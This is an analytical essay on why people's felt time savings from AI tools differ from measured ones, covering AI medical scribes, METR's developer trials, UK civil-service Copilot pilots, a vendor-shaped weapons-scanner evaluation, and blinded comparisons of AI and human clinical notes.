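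The saving is 2 minutes per scheduled hour, well under half the reduction that Adler-Milstein and colleagues logged at UCSF, although the two studies used different log data and covered different periods. Total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes, which is less than the fall in time on notes and suggests that clinicians used some of the saved time for other tasks, such as answering patients' messages. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27.3 minutes on notes, but only about a third of adopters used it that much.

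Felt and logged savings seem to differ most for work outside clinic hours, as they did in the Hawaiian pilot. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed clinicians at several centres before they got a scribe and again after 30 days, and found that they reported spending less time on notes after hours. In the JAMA study, logged after-hours work fell by 3.1 minutes per eight scheduled hours, which could be chance, though some alternative analyses found a significant drop. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found no difference in after-hours documentation per appointment. Clinicians may find evening work hard to estimate because they do it in short stretches between other things, with no appointment book to check it against.

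The financial benefit in the JAMA study was small. Rotenstein and colleagues priced each clinician's visits at Medicare's 2025 rates and estimated that a scribe brought in an extra $167 a month per adopter (95% confidence interval $87 to $248). That is about a sixth of the $1,004 one health system has reported. Adopters had about one extra visit every two weeks, although none of the five systems required them to see more patients in return for a scribe. Changes in coding may also have contributed to the revenue.

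A hospital can save much more by replacing human scribes. At Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35 after the AI scribe was introduced, and Afshar and Baumann report that spending on human scribes fell by $4.4 million. The health system plans to use the savings to cover a $2 million budget cut. An administrator there who praises the AI scribe has a stake in it, but can also cite financial records.

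### Programmers who thought they were faster

The best-known gap between felt and measured time savings comes from programming. Between February and June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who maintained large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and change). The developers listed tasks from their own to-do lists and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI.

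*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares the estimates with the result. It reports that tasks took about 56% longer than the developers had expected, and the developers' forecast in the table is derived from that finding.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on task time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
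| Developers' forecast | About 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The gap between belief and measurement is clearer, since developers still thought after doing the work that AI had made them faster, and their estimate was off by about 40 percentage points.

People can also underestimate how much time coding tools save. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, described in the same review, freelancers wrote a small, self-contained program. Those with Copilot finished about 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. A task with a clear start and finish may be easier to judge. The tool also helped a lot on this task, which left less room to overestimate.

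The slowdown result is now out of date. METR's developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old, and AI has since become much better at programming. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more).

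METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger, mainly because the developers keenest on AI did not take part. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

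A trial could greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has eight 2-hour tasks that AI shortens by 5% and two 20-hour tasks that it shortens to 2 hours each. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 19.2, a saving of 66%. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the trial measures a saving of 5%. METR thinks the actual bias is smaller, because the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

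METR also found that some developers did not finish all their tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none. Others struggled to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. Both the felt and the measured saving are harder to define when a developer supervises several agents at once, because the tasks overlap in time.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses METR's data to estimate a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much.

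The time people feel they save with AI has kept growing. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The speed and value estimates can both be accurate, because a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week even though nobody really needed it. Respondents also recalled that in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group, AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable.

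METR looked more closely at seven people who had given at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. But nobody has logged these respondents' time, so the survey doesn't show how much of a reported threefold speedup is real, though a large part of it could be with current tools.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of coding assistants, finds the same pattern in the wider literature. Positive findings are strongest where researchers asked developers about their productivity, and neutral or negative findings are more common where researchers measured it. Objective measures also have weaknesses. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compares a survey in which 82.3% of developers felt more productive with logs of how much they typed. Characters typed per month rose much faster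 among AI users than among non-users, but this could reflect either higher productivity or more typing with no time saved.

### What the gaps say about incentives

Neither the UCSF doctors nor METR's developers had a purchase to justify. UCSF's faculty practice had chosen the scribe, and UCSF did not tie it to higher billing or productivity. METR paid its developers by the hour, so they gained nothing by claiming to have finished quickly.

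The outside forecasters are even stronger evidence that people can overestimate savings without such a stake. They weren't going to use the tools, yet they were further off than the developers. One of the researchers said that forecasters remained far too optimistic even after METR told them how experienced the developers were, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Economists and machine learning experts gave almost identical forecasts. If a professional interest in AI's success were inflating the estimates, the machine learning experts would probably have been noticeably more optimistic.

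These cases show that a buyer's stake isn't a necessary cause, but other interests could still have affected the reports. The UCSF doctors wanted less paperwork, and favourable feedback could help them keep a scribe they liked. They also had a reason to understate the time saved, since doctors with spare time can be given more patients. The study doesn't show which of these mattered more, or whether either did.

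The researchers also had ties to scribe companies. Adler-Milstein sits on the scientific advisory board of Augmedix, another scribe company, and owns stock in it. Six of the co-authors work for UCSF Health, a customer of Ambience. They still reported that doctors' impressions did not track the logs, a finding that a scribe company would be unlikely to want.

Having a stake in an AI tool could still add to the other causes of the gap between felt and logged savings. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, compares METR's first trial with a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own staff, who reported a 50% gain in productivity. The review attributes the difference to the method of measurement alone because both studies used models from 2025. That goes too far, since the two groups also worked on different code in different ways, and Anthropic's employees were rating a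 product that their company sells. Their estimate may be honest and even accurate, but the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from self-reporting and how much from the employees' stake in the product.

METR's own employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group in its survey. METR suspects that they corrected their answers because they knew about the earlier trial, though it thinks they may have overcorrected. They may also have had a stake in giving low answers, since METR is known for showing that developers overestimate their gains.

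To measure how much a buyer's stake adds to the overestimate, a study should therefore compare buyers' estimates with those of people who have no such stake, not just with the logs. Suppose an AI scribe saves 8 minutes a day according to the logs, but clinicians with no say over the budget put the saving at 20 minutes and the managers who bought it put it at 30. Ordinary misjudgement could account for 12 of the managers' 22 excess minutes. Only the other 10 could come from having bought the scribe, and some of those might arise because the managers don't use it themselves.

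None of these studies makes that comparison. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about the gains from AI, rather than the people doing the work, because managers and researchers might give better grounded and less biased answers. That could be right for researchers who have seen the data. But if the hypothesis about cost-cutting tools is correct, managers who approved the spending are especially likely to overestimate the gains, so a company that follows this advice should check some of the managers' answers against logs.

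*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* notes that studies of coding assistants tend to report productivity gains but often negative assessments of the AI itself. This fits poorly with the idea that users simply want the tool to look good, since that wish should raise both. Developers who complain about the tool's suggestions and still feel faster are more likely to be misjudging their time, or to be getting something else from the tool that feels like speed.

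### Less mental effort

Relief from mental effort could explain why doctors feel that a scribe saves them time. Without a scribe, a doctor has to hold a conversation, decide what matters in it and remember it until there is time to write, whereas a doctor with a scribe edits a draft. Adler-Milstein and colleagues point out that not having to remember could feel like saved time even if the minutes spent on notes stay the same.

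Several results fit this explanation. In the Hawaiian pilot, providers' ratings of how mentally demanding notes were to write fell from 12.3 to 6.6 on a 20-point scale, and Harvey and colleagues suggest that scribes may be useful for "mental offloading" even when they save less time than users believe. Nearly all of the ten Wisconsin participants interviewed said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the scribe. Rebecca Mishuris, the JAMA study's senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the modest time savings are unlikely to fully explain the drops in burnout found in earlier studies.

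Pearlman and colleagues also found that scribe users completed their records sooner, a benefit that minutes spent on notes don't measure. Scribe users' median time in notes fell only from 7.5 minutes per appointment to 7.0. But the median delay before they completed a visit's record fell from 24.4 hours to 17.3, while it rose slightly in the control group. A doctor who goes home with no notes outstanding may well feel that the scribe has saved a whole evening, even if the notes would have taken only 20 minutes.

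Most of the evidence for lower effort comes from the same people whose time estimates are in doubt. They knew they had a scribe, and whatever inflates their sense of time saved could also lead them to overstate how much less tired they feel. Burnout results are mixed. Among the clinicians surveyed by Olson and colleagues, the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days, but in Hawaii the fall was small enough to be due to chance. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the certainty of the evidence on scribes as limited. It also cites single studies in which AI for reading scans and for sepsis alerts increased clinicians' workload.

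The sacrifices people make to keep a tool are better evidence of how much they value it than their survey answers. Developers turned down $50 an hour from METR rather than do half their work without AI, and one developer from the first trial hesitated to return because "I really like using AI!" Their reluctance shows that they value AI, but not whether they value it for speed or ease. METR's survey also asked people how much pay they would forgo to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary, but nobody had to give up any pay, and METR treats the figure as weak evidence.

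If the relief is real, a doctor who says that a scribe "saves time" may be wrong about the minutes but still right that the scribe is worth having. The error becomes harmful when an employer takes the claim literally. Adler-Milstein and colleagues warn that if the doctors who feel they save time are not the ones who actually do, asking them to see more patients could cancel out the improvement in their well-being.

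## Government pilots that relied on staff reports

Doctors and programmers often misjudge how much time AI saves them, and civil servants may well do the same. In autumn 2024, British government departments began giving thousands of staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers the largest trial. The Department for Business and Trade published *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), and the Department for Work and Pensions published *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). All three studies relied mainly on what staff reported.

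| | Government Digital Service | Department for Work and Pensions | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 3,549 | 1,000 |
| Replies | 7,115 | 1,716 users, 2,535 non-users | 300 |
| Source of time figures | Users' estimates of their daily saving | Both groups' estimates for eight routine tasks | Users' estimates for each task in a one-week diary |
| Main result | 26 minutes saved a day | 19 minutes saved | 72% satisfied, no robust evidence of higher productivity |

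The three results are not fully independent, because both departments also took part in the cross-government trial.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

Near the end of its three-month trial, the Government Digital Service asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose from bands that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The evaluators took the midpoint of each band, counted the top band as 60 minutes, and calculated an average of 26 minutes a day.

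Only about 36% of licence holders answered the survey. The UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, a press release from June 2025, describes the reported time saving as an average across all 20,000 participants and equates the total to giving 1,130 people a full year back. That is correct only if the people who didn't answer saved as much as those who did. If they saved half as much, the true average would be about 18 minutes a day, and if they saved nothing it would be about 9. Respondents probably used Copilot more than most licence holders. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, whereas about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days.

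The answer options also didn't let people report lost time. Anyone Copilot slowed down could only pick the lowest band, which also covered people who noticed no clear saving and was chosen by 17% of respondents. This flaw probably matters less than the missing answers, because even if that whole 17% had lost ten minutes a day, the average saving would fall by only about two minutes.

### A comparison with non-users

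The Department for Work and Pensions improved on this design by also surveying staff without licences, chosen to match the users' mix of grades and business areas. It then used regression, a statistical method that adjusts for differences between groups, to estimate how much time Copilot saved on eight routine tasks such as writing emails.

The Department for Work and Pensions' headline figure of 19 minutes seems to be an average per task rather than a daily total. It matches the average of the separate estimates for the eight tasks, which run from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. Adding the eight estimates together would give a daily saving of more than two and a half hours, which is hard to believe because only 30% of users said in the same survey that Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. The department also describes the underlying measure in one place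 as time spent on tasks and in another as time saved. Either way, the 19 minutes is not a lower estimate of the daily saving that the Government Digital Service put at 26 minutes. Applying the midpoint method to the Work and Pensions users' own estimates of their daily saving gives about 37 minutes.

The result also depends heavily on adjusting for people's interest in AI. The estimate was 10 minutes with no adjustments and changed little after accounting for grade, age, job and health, but adding interest in AI raised it to 19. The department argues that enthusiasts would spend longer on these tasks without Copilot. That is possible, and the department had committed to this model before it collected the data. But it asked users about their initial interest only after they had used Copilot for months. People who came to like the tool may remember being more enthusiastic at the start than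 they were, and adjusting for an answer that Copilot itself influenced can push the estimate in either direction.

The same adjustments lowered the estimated benefit for job satisfaction from 0.70 to 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, as one would expect if enthusiasts tend to give more positive answers.

### The Business and Trade pilot, step by step

The Department for Business and Trade gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers. It assigned the rest to staff chosen at random within each directorate and grade, so that the pilot would not consist only of enthusiasts.

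In November 2024, the department asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week. For each task they did with Copilot, they recorded how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used the output, and whether they would have done the task without a licence. The department received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%. Volunteers wrote 82% of them, so roughly 35% of volunteers replied, compared with about 18% of the randomly chosen staff.

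Among diary keepers, 72% were satisfied with Copilot, fewer than 1% were dissatisfied, and 19% skipped the question. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between volunteers and randomly chosen participants. This is some evidence that recruiting volunteers did not inflate the ratings much, but only about 54 of the randomly chosen participants sent in a diary, and they may have been keener than those who did not.

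The department calculated the time saved on a task by subtracting the time it took with Copilot from the estimated time without it. If a person did not use the output, or did the task only because Copilot was available, the department counted all the time spent as lost. For example, if an official spends half an hour making slides with Copilot and thinks the job would otherwise have taken two hours, that counts as 1.5 hours saved. If the official then discards the slides, it counts as half an hour lost instead.

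This rule makes sense for discarded work but less sense for extra tasks, because a summary that nobody would otherwise have written may still be useful.

| Task | Hours saved, uncorrected | After counting unused output as a loss | After also counting extra tasks as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
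| Summarising research | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Meeting notes and summaries | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Scheduling | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The average saving falls from about 63 minutes a task to about 27 when each kind of task is weighted by how often it appears in the diaries. Most of the drop comes from extra tasks, which people would not otherwise have done. A large part of the saving people felt came from doing this extra work quickly.

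The corrected savings average about 25 minutes a day across all 300 diary keepers and a five-day week, almost the same as the Government Digital Service's figure. This may be a coincidence, since the Digital Service made no such corrections. Without the corrections, the Business and Trade figure would be nearly an hour a day.

### Eleven observed sessions

The department knew that enthusiasts might exaggerate in their diaries, so it also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Participants analysed a spreadsheet and made a slide in half of the sessions, and compared two reports and wrote an email in the rest. The researchers timed the work from recordings. An analyst then gave each output blinded ratings from 1 to 5.

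| Task | Minutes with Copilot / without | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet analysis | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Report summary | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Email | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |

Copilot users summarised the reports in less than a third of the time, and the analyst gave their summaries higher marks. But they were slower and less accurate on the spreadsheet. Diary keepers had reported saving more than half an hour each time they used Copilot for data analysis, and they were satisfied in at least 74% of cases.

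The department says the results for slides also conflict with the diaries, because observed users were nearly eight minutes faster while the diaries show no saving. The two results may be compatible, since a tool that makes poor slides quickly would produce both. Diary keepers reported saving 0.8 hours on presentations before the corrections, but most of that saving disappeared because they had not used the output.

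Each of these averages comes from at most three people, so one unusually skilled participant could reverse it. The department advises caution. But it still concludes that the observed tasks show "similar trends" to the diaries and that bias therefore had little effect on the time savings, even though its results section describes two of the four tasks as conflicting.

### The missing counterfactual

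The pilot also lacked good evidence of what would have happened without Copilot. The department took no measurements before the pilot began, and it included non-users only in the interviews and observed tasks. It could have run a much stronger study, because it had already given about 300 licences to staff at random. It could have asked those staff and a random sample of colleagues who were not selected the same questions about their work.

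The department found no robust evidence that time savings led to higher productivity, but this does not show that Copilot failed to raise it, because productivity was not a key aim of the pilot and the department collected little data on it. A handful of colleagues without Copilot licences had noticed no improvement. Some users said they spent the saved time on training or a lunchtime walk, which may have benefited them without increasing their output.

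### How the design of a pilot can favour a yes

All three evaluations recorded complaints as well as praise, but several features of the trials made favourable results more likely.

The most obvious problem is that the users were volunteers. The Department for Work and Pensions gave Copilot licences to whoever came forward first, often with a nomination from a manager or colleague. Users were far more interested in Copilot and had far more experience with AI than non-users, though the two groups differed only slightly in grade and business area.

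Colleagues who promote a tool can add to this. Work and Pensions staff described early adopters who demonstrated Copilot to colleagues and encouraged them to apply. This is a good way to teach people a new tool, but someone whose manager recommended it may be reluctant to call it useless. The Government Digital Service also collected success stories from departments but made no similar collection of failures, although its focus groups did raise problems. Social pressure can also discourage use, as some Business and Trade users said their colleagues had done with Copilot.

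Usage figures came from Microsoft's dashboard. There is no sign that they were wrong, but they depend heavily on the time window. The Digital Service counted anyone who had used Copilot at least once in the past 30 days as active, and reported adoption of around 80%. In the Department for Business and Trade, 64% of licence holders used it in an average week and 30% on an average working day. A buyer who saw only the 80% figure could easily think most people use the tool every day. None of these figures measures whether people used what Copilot produced.

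The Work and Pensions survey ran in February 2025, when users' licences were due to expire at the end of March, and 77% of users were extremely interested in keeping theirs. The department acknowledges that this interest may have influenced their estimates of time saved.

The UK government presented the 26 minutes as part of a push to save £45 billion, mostly by simplifying and automating public services, and its press release included praise from the head of Microsoft UK. The savings target probably influenced how ministers presented the result more than what staff wrote in a survey six months earlier. The release also quotes a Department for Work and Pensions "work coach", who helps people look for jobs, as having been involved in the trial. But according to the department's own evaluation, frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres had no access to Copilot during its trial, so the coach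 may have used a different version.

### What these studies cannot show about motive

None of the three studies varied what staff stood to gain, so they cannot distinguish the effect of self-interest from honest misjudgement. It is also unclear whether staff had more reason overall to overstate the savings or to understate them. Staff would not receive any of the £45 billion, and some Work and Pensions users worried that Copilot might eventually replace them, which gave them a reason to understate the savings.

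In the Government Digital Service survey, staff in the middle grades agreed with the listed benefits of Copilot about 55% of the time, compared with about 45% for both the most senior and the most junior grades. This is some evidence against the idea that responsibility for budgets makes people more favourable, since senior officials might then have been the most enthusiastic. But senior officials also do different work, which Copilot may suit less well, and few of them would have had to justify buying it.

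A department could measure how much wanting to keep Copilot raises users' estimates. It would tell a randomly chosen group that their answers would help decide whether they kept their licences, and tell the other users that it had already decided.

### A weapons scanner and a test paid for by its maker

In the Copilot trials, the government ran the surveys and wrote up the results. Vendors sometimes have much more control. The American company Evolv Technologies sells AI weapons scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In March 2022, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, published a report in which practitioners and industry experts gave Evolv's scanner an average of 2.84 out of 3. In *NCS⁴ and Evolv Express®*, a post on Evolv's website, Abraham called NCS4 a "trusted, fully independent third party".

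*NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, an investigation by the security trade publication IPVM, challenges that description using more than 1,000 pages of documents. The published report did not mention that Evolv had paid for the test or that it had sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, which had a list price of $10,000 each. Two people familiar with the costs put the price of the test at about $20,000.

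Evolv also drafted the scoring criteria and delivered the final version the day before the field test. According to IPVM, the criteria gave far more weight to minor features, such as working LED lights, than to finding weapons. Averaging scores on such criteria can hide a serious failure. With 20 equally weighted criteria, a scanner that scored 3 on 19 easy ones and 0 on detecting knives would still average 2.85.

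The unpublished results were much less favorable. IPVM reports that the scanner detected 53% of all knives tested. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, cites a BBC report that the scanner missed large knives 42% of the time. The group also quotes the evaluators' advice to be fully transparent with potential customers, which appeared in the private version of the report but not the public one.

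IPVM and NCS4 disagree about who edited the report. IPVM obtained at least 14 drafts with tracked changes under the names of Evolv executives. Evolv removed test results and evaluators' comments, and Abraham changed a statement that umbrellas and other harmless items "will" cause false alarms to say that they "may". The public version has 25 pages, according to NBC 5 Chicago, and IPVM says the deletions cut the original draft by more than half. NCS4 replied that Evolv made no direct edits, that tracked changes were used only to collect feedback, that NCS4 approved the original documents, and that evaluators approved any changes to their own comments. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Evolv wrote the deletions into the drafts but NCS4 made the final decision about what to publish.

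The scores are also in dispute. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete a score of 2.3 for the scanner's audible alert, though Evolv told IPVM that it never asked for any scores to be changed. NCS4 kept the score. Another item had received a 2.0, which Evolv called "a bit low", and it appeared in the final report without a rating. NCS4 said that the evaluators had not observed it adequately, although its first draft listed ratings from all three.

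Evolv defended the separate private report by arguing that publishing the details would show people how to evade the scanners. That concern is reasonable for some of the results, but it doesn't explain why the public report left out who had paid.

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 5–0 to take Evolv to court over its advertising, including a claim that the scanners cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The complaint described a school where a scanner had reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. After the stabbing, officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the FTC also alleged that Evolv had failed to disclose that it helped to design the test behind the NCS4 report, worked with NCS4 to remove negative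 findings and sponsored the luncheons.

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the order, which prohibits misleading claims about test results and labour costs and lets some schools cancel their contracts. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company says that it disagrees with the allegations and that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". Evolv's interim chief executive told the BBC that the inquiry concerned "past marketing language".

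The experts who watched the scanner recorded its failures and recommended telling customers about them, so they do not seem to have been the main problem. Evolv influenced the verdict by writing the criteria beforehand and cutting the findings afterwards. Checking only the evaluators for conflicts of interest would therefore have missed most of what went wrong. Evolv now lists a test it commissioned in 2024 separately from its other outside tests, and shares the report with customers under a confidentiality agreement.

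## Blinded ratings of AI and human work

The evaluators who scored Evolv's scanner knew whose product they were testing, and so did the doctors and civil servants who rated their own AI tools. If experts overrate AI because they want it to succeed, they should give it lower scores in a blinded comparison, where they can't tell which work is the AI's.

### What blinding removes and what it leaves

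If an AI scribe's notes look like those written by people, blinding prevents doctors who hope to keep the scribe from favoring its notes and doctors who distrust AI from marking them down. Because blinding removes the effects of both the rater's stake in the tool and their general attitude to AI, a fall in AI's scores would not show which of the two had inflated them.

Blinding doesn't remove a rater's general leniency or harshness, but this does little harm when the same person scores both kinds of work. A rater who takes a point off everything will give the AI's note 3 instead of 4 and the human's 3.5 instead of 4.5, so the gap will still be half a point.

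Raters' taste also still affects blinded ratings. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes the benchmark Legal Research Bench, for which attorneys judged answers against a shared list of yes-or-no items. Their agreement was still only 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rater's stake can also shape their taste. Doctors at a clinic that bills more for fully documented visits may have learned to admire long notes, and they would then prefer a wordy AI note even without knowing that an AI wrote it.

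The style of the work can also reveal its source. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators, not necessarily specialists, compared AI answers with real ones from an online platform. They judged the AI's answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%. Answering both questions together may have influenced them, but raters who can identify the source this easily are not effectively blinded. Researchers can check for this by asking raters to guess the source after scoring the work.

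Blinding the raters does not blind the people who design the test, who still choose the tasks, the criteria and the human competition. AI developers run blinded tests as well. In one described in *Thomson* (2026), 35 attorney editors chose between anonymised answers, but the developer's own system had legal tools that its competitors lacked. (The developer also tested it without most of them.)

### Eleven AI scribes at the Veterans Health Administration

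In April 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues published a blinded test of AI scribes at the Veterans Health Administration. They recorded five simulated primary care visits with trained actors as patients. AI scribes from 11 companies and 18 human note-takers then wrote notes from the same recordings. The human note-takers included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

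Each visit yielded 11 AI notes and three human ones, and six blinded raters scored each note, according to NEJM Clinician. That makes only 15 human notes, so some of the 18 note-takers cannot have had a note of their own in the comparison. In all, 30 raters took part, using a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), a questionnaire for judging medical notes. They scored ten qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from hallucination (made-up content), each on a five-point scale, so a perfect note scores 50.

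*Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026) reports the average scores for each visit.

| Visit | Difficulty in the recording | Human notes | AI notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician wore masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse care manager | None added | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
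| Pharmacy consultation | Patient had an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient | Patient and clinician had accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

Human notes scored higher every time. The first three gaps are statistically significant and the last two could be chance.

The noisy back-pain visit accounts for more than half of the total gap. The AI notes scored an average of 8.6 points lower across all five visits, but only 4.9 points lower without that visit. The smaller number is more relevant to a clinic with quiet rooms. Noise doesn't explain the whole gap, because the AI notes also scored significantly lower for the heart-failure visit, which had no noise, masks or unfamiliar accents. Melillo (2026), reporting on Reddy's presentation of the results, says the noisy visit was also the one with masks, which would make it even less typical.

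Reddy told the audience that the AI's note for this visit was "essentially half as good" as the human one. The ratio is hard to interpret, because a note that gets the lowest mark on all ten qualities still scores 10. Above that minimum, the AI notes earned less than a third of the points that the human notes did. The averages are also imprecise. A news report, *Study* (2026), gives 95% confidence intervals of 15.4 to 25.2 for the AI notes and 37.4 to 50.3 for the human notes. The human average comes from only three notes, and the upper limit of its interval is above the maximum possible score.

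An average over 11 products can also hide big differences between them. If six scribes had scored 12 on the noisy visit and the other five had scored 30, the average would be about 20, close to the real result. A hospital would then have good reason to buy one of the five and avoid the six. Contractual limits prevented Reddy and colleagues from reporting results for specific vendors, so buyers cannot learn from the study which scribes performed best.

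The raters marked the AI notes lower on all ten qualities. The gaps were largest for thoroughness (1.2 points out of 5), organisation (1.1) and usefulness (1.0), and smaller for freedom from hallucination (0.9) and from bias (0.7). These figures pool all the visits, so the noisy visit probably widened the gaps.

The study may also make AI scribes look worse than they are in practice. The raters scored unedited drafts, but doctors are supposed to correct a draft before they sign it. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that researchers have yet to study the edited note "that would actually go into the chart". The human note-takers worked from a recording, without the pressures of a real clinic. A doctor who writes notes at nine in the evening after seeing 20 patients might score below 43.8. However, Reddy and colleagues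 did not include professional scribes, who might have scored higher than the clinicians.

Aaron Tierney and Kristine Lee raised some of these points in a commentary published with the study and called for tests of real-world performance. Both work within Kaiser Permanente, which has given an AI scribe to more than 7,000 physicians, according to *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*. Their employer therefore has an interest in scribes looking good, but their objections are still sound.

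The VHA paid for the study and might buy scribes itself. If it wanted the savings, that would have biased the result in the scribes' favour, but Reddy and colleagues' result was unfavourable to them.

### A health system's pilot and a vendor's study

Two earlier assessments by interested parties rated AI scribes much more highly. In the first, the University of California, Davis tried a scribe with 31 volunteer doctors in July and August 2024. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports that the doctors checked 356 of the 7,545 drafts and that 94.7% of these were "free from significant errors".

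The doctors rated drafts from their own visits, so they knew that an AI had written them. For each draft, they recorded whether it left something out, included something by accident, contained a hallucination or showed bias. They then rated each error's potential for harm from 0 to 5, and only errors rated 4 or 5 counted as "significant". A note that wrongly stated that the patient was on methadone was rated 3, so it did not count. Only 68% of the drafts raised no concerns. Both percentages accurately summarize the same ratings, but a hospital that heard only the first would think much better of the scribe.

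If the drafts that the doctors checked were typical, the remaining 5.3% amounts to about 400 of the 7,545 drafts, each with an error that could cause serious harm. Taylor says that careful review "remains imperative". The doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft, but they left about 15% of drafts unedited.

The second assessment came from the scribe company Suki. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (2025), Palm, Manikantan and colleagues used recordings of 97 real visits in five specialties. One physician per specialty wrote notes from the same recordings and transcripts that Suki's software used. Two blinded reviewers from the same specialty then scored both notes for every visit. The human notes averaged 4.25 out of 5 and the AI notes 4.20, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI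 notes and 20% of the human notes, but they preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the human note 39% of the time.

| | VHA study | UC Davis pilot | Suki study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 30 blinded clinicians | 31 doctors, rating drafts of their own visits | Two blinded reviewers per specialty |
| Human comparison | Three notes per visit | None | One note per visit, by one author per specialty |
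| Visits | Simulated, some with noise or masks | Real | Real, without the worst recordings |
| What the raters judged | Ten qualities of a note | Four kinds of error and their potential for harm | Ten qualities, plus whether the note had hallucinations |
| Main result | AI lower in all five visits | 94.7% without an error rated 4 or 5 | AI lower by 0.05 points out of 5 |

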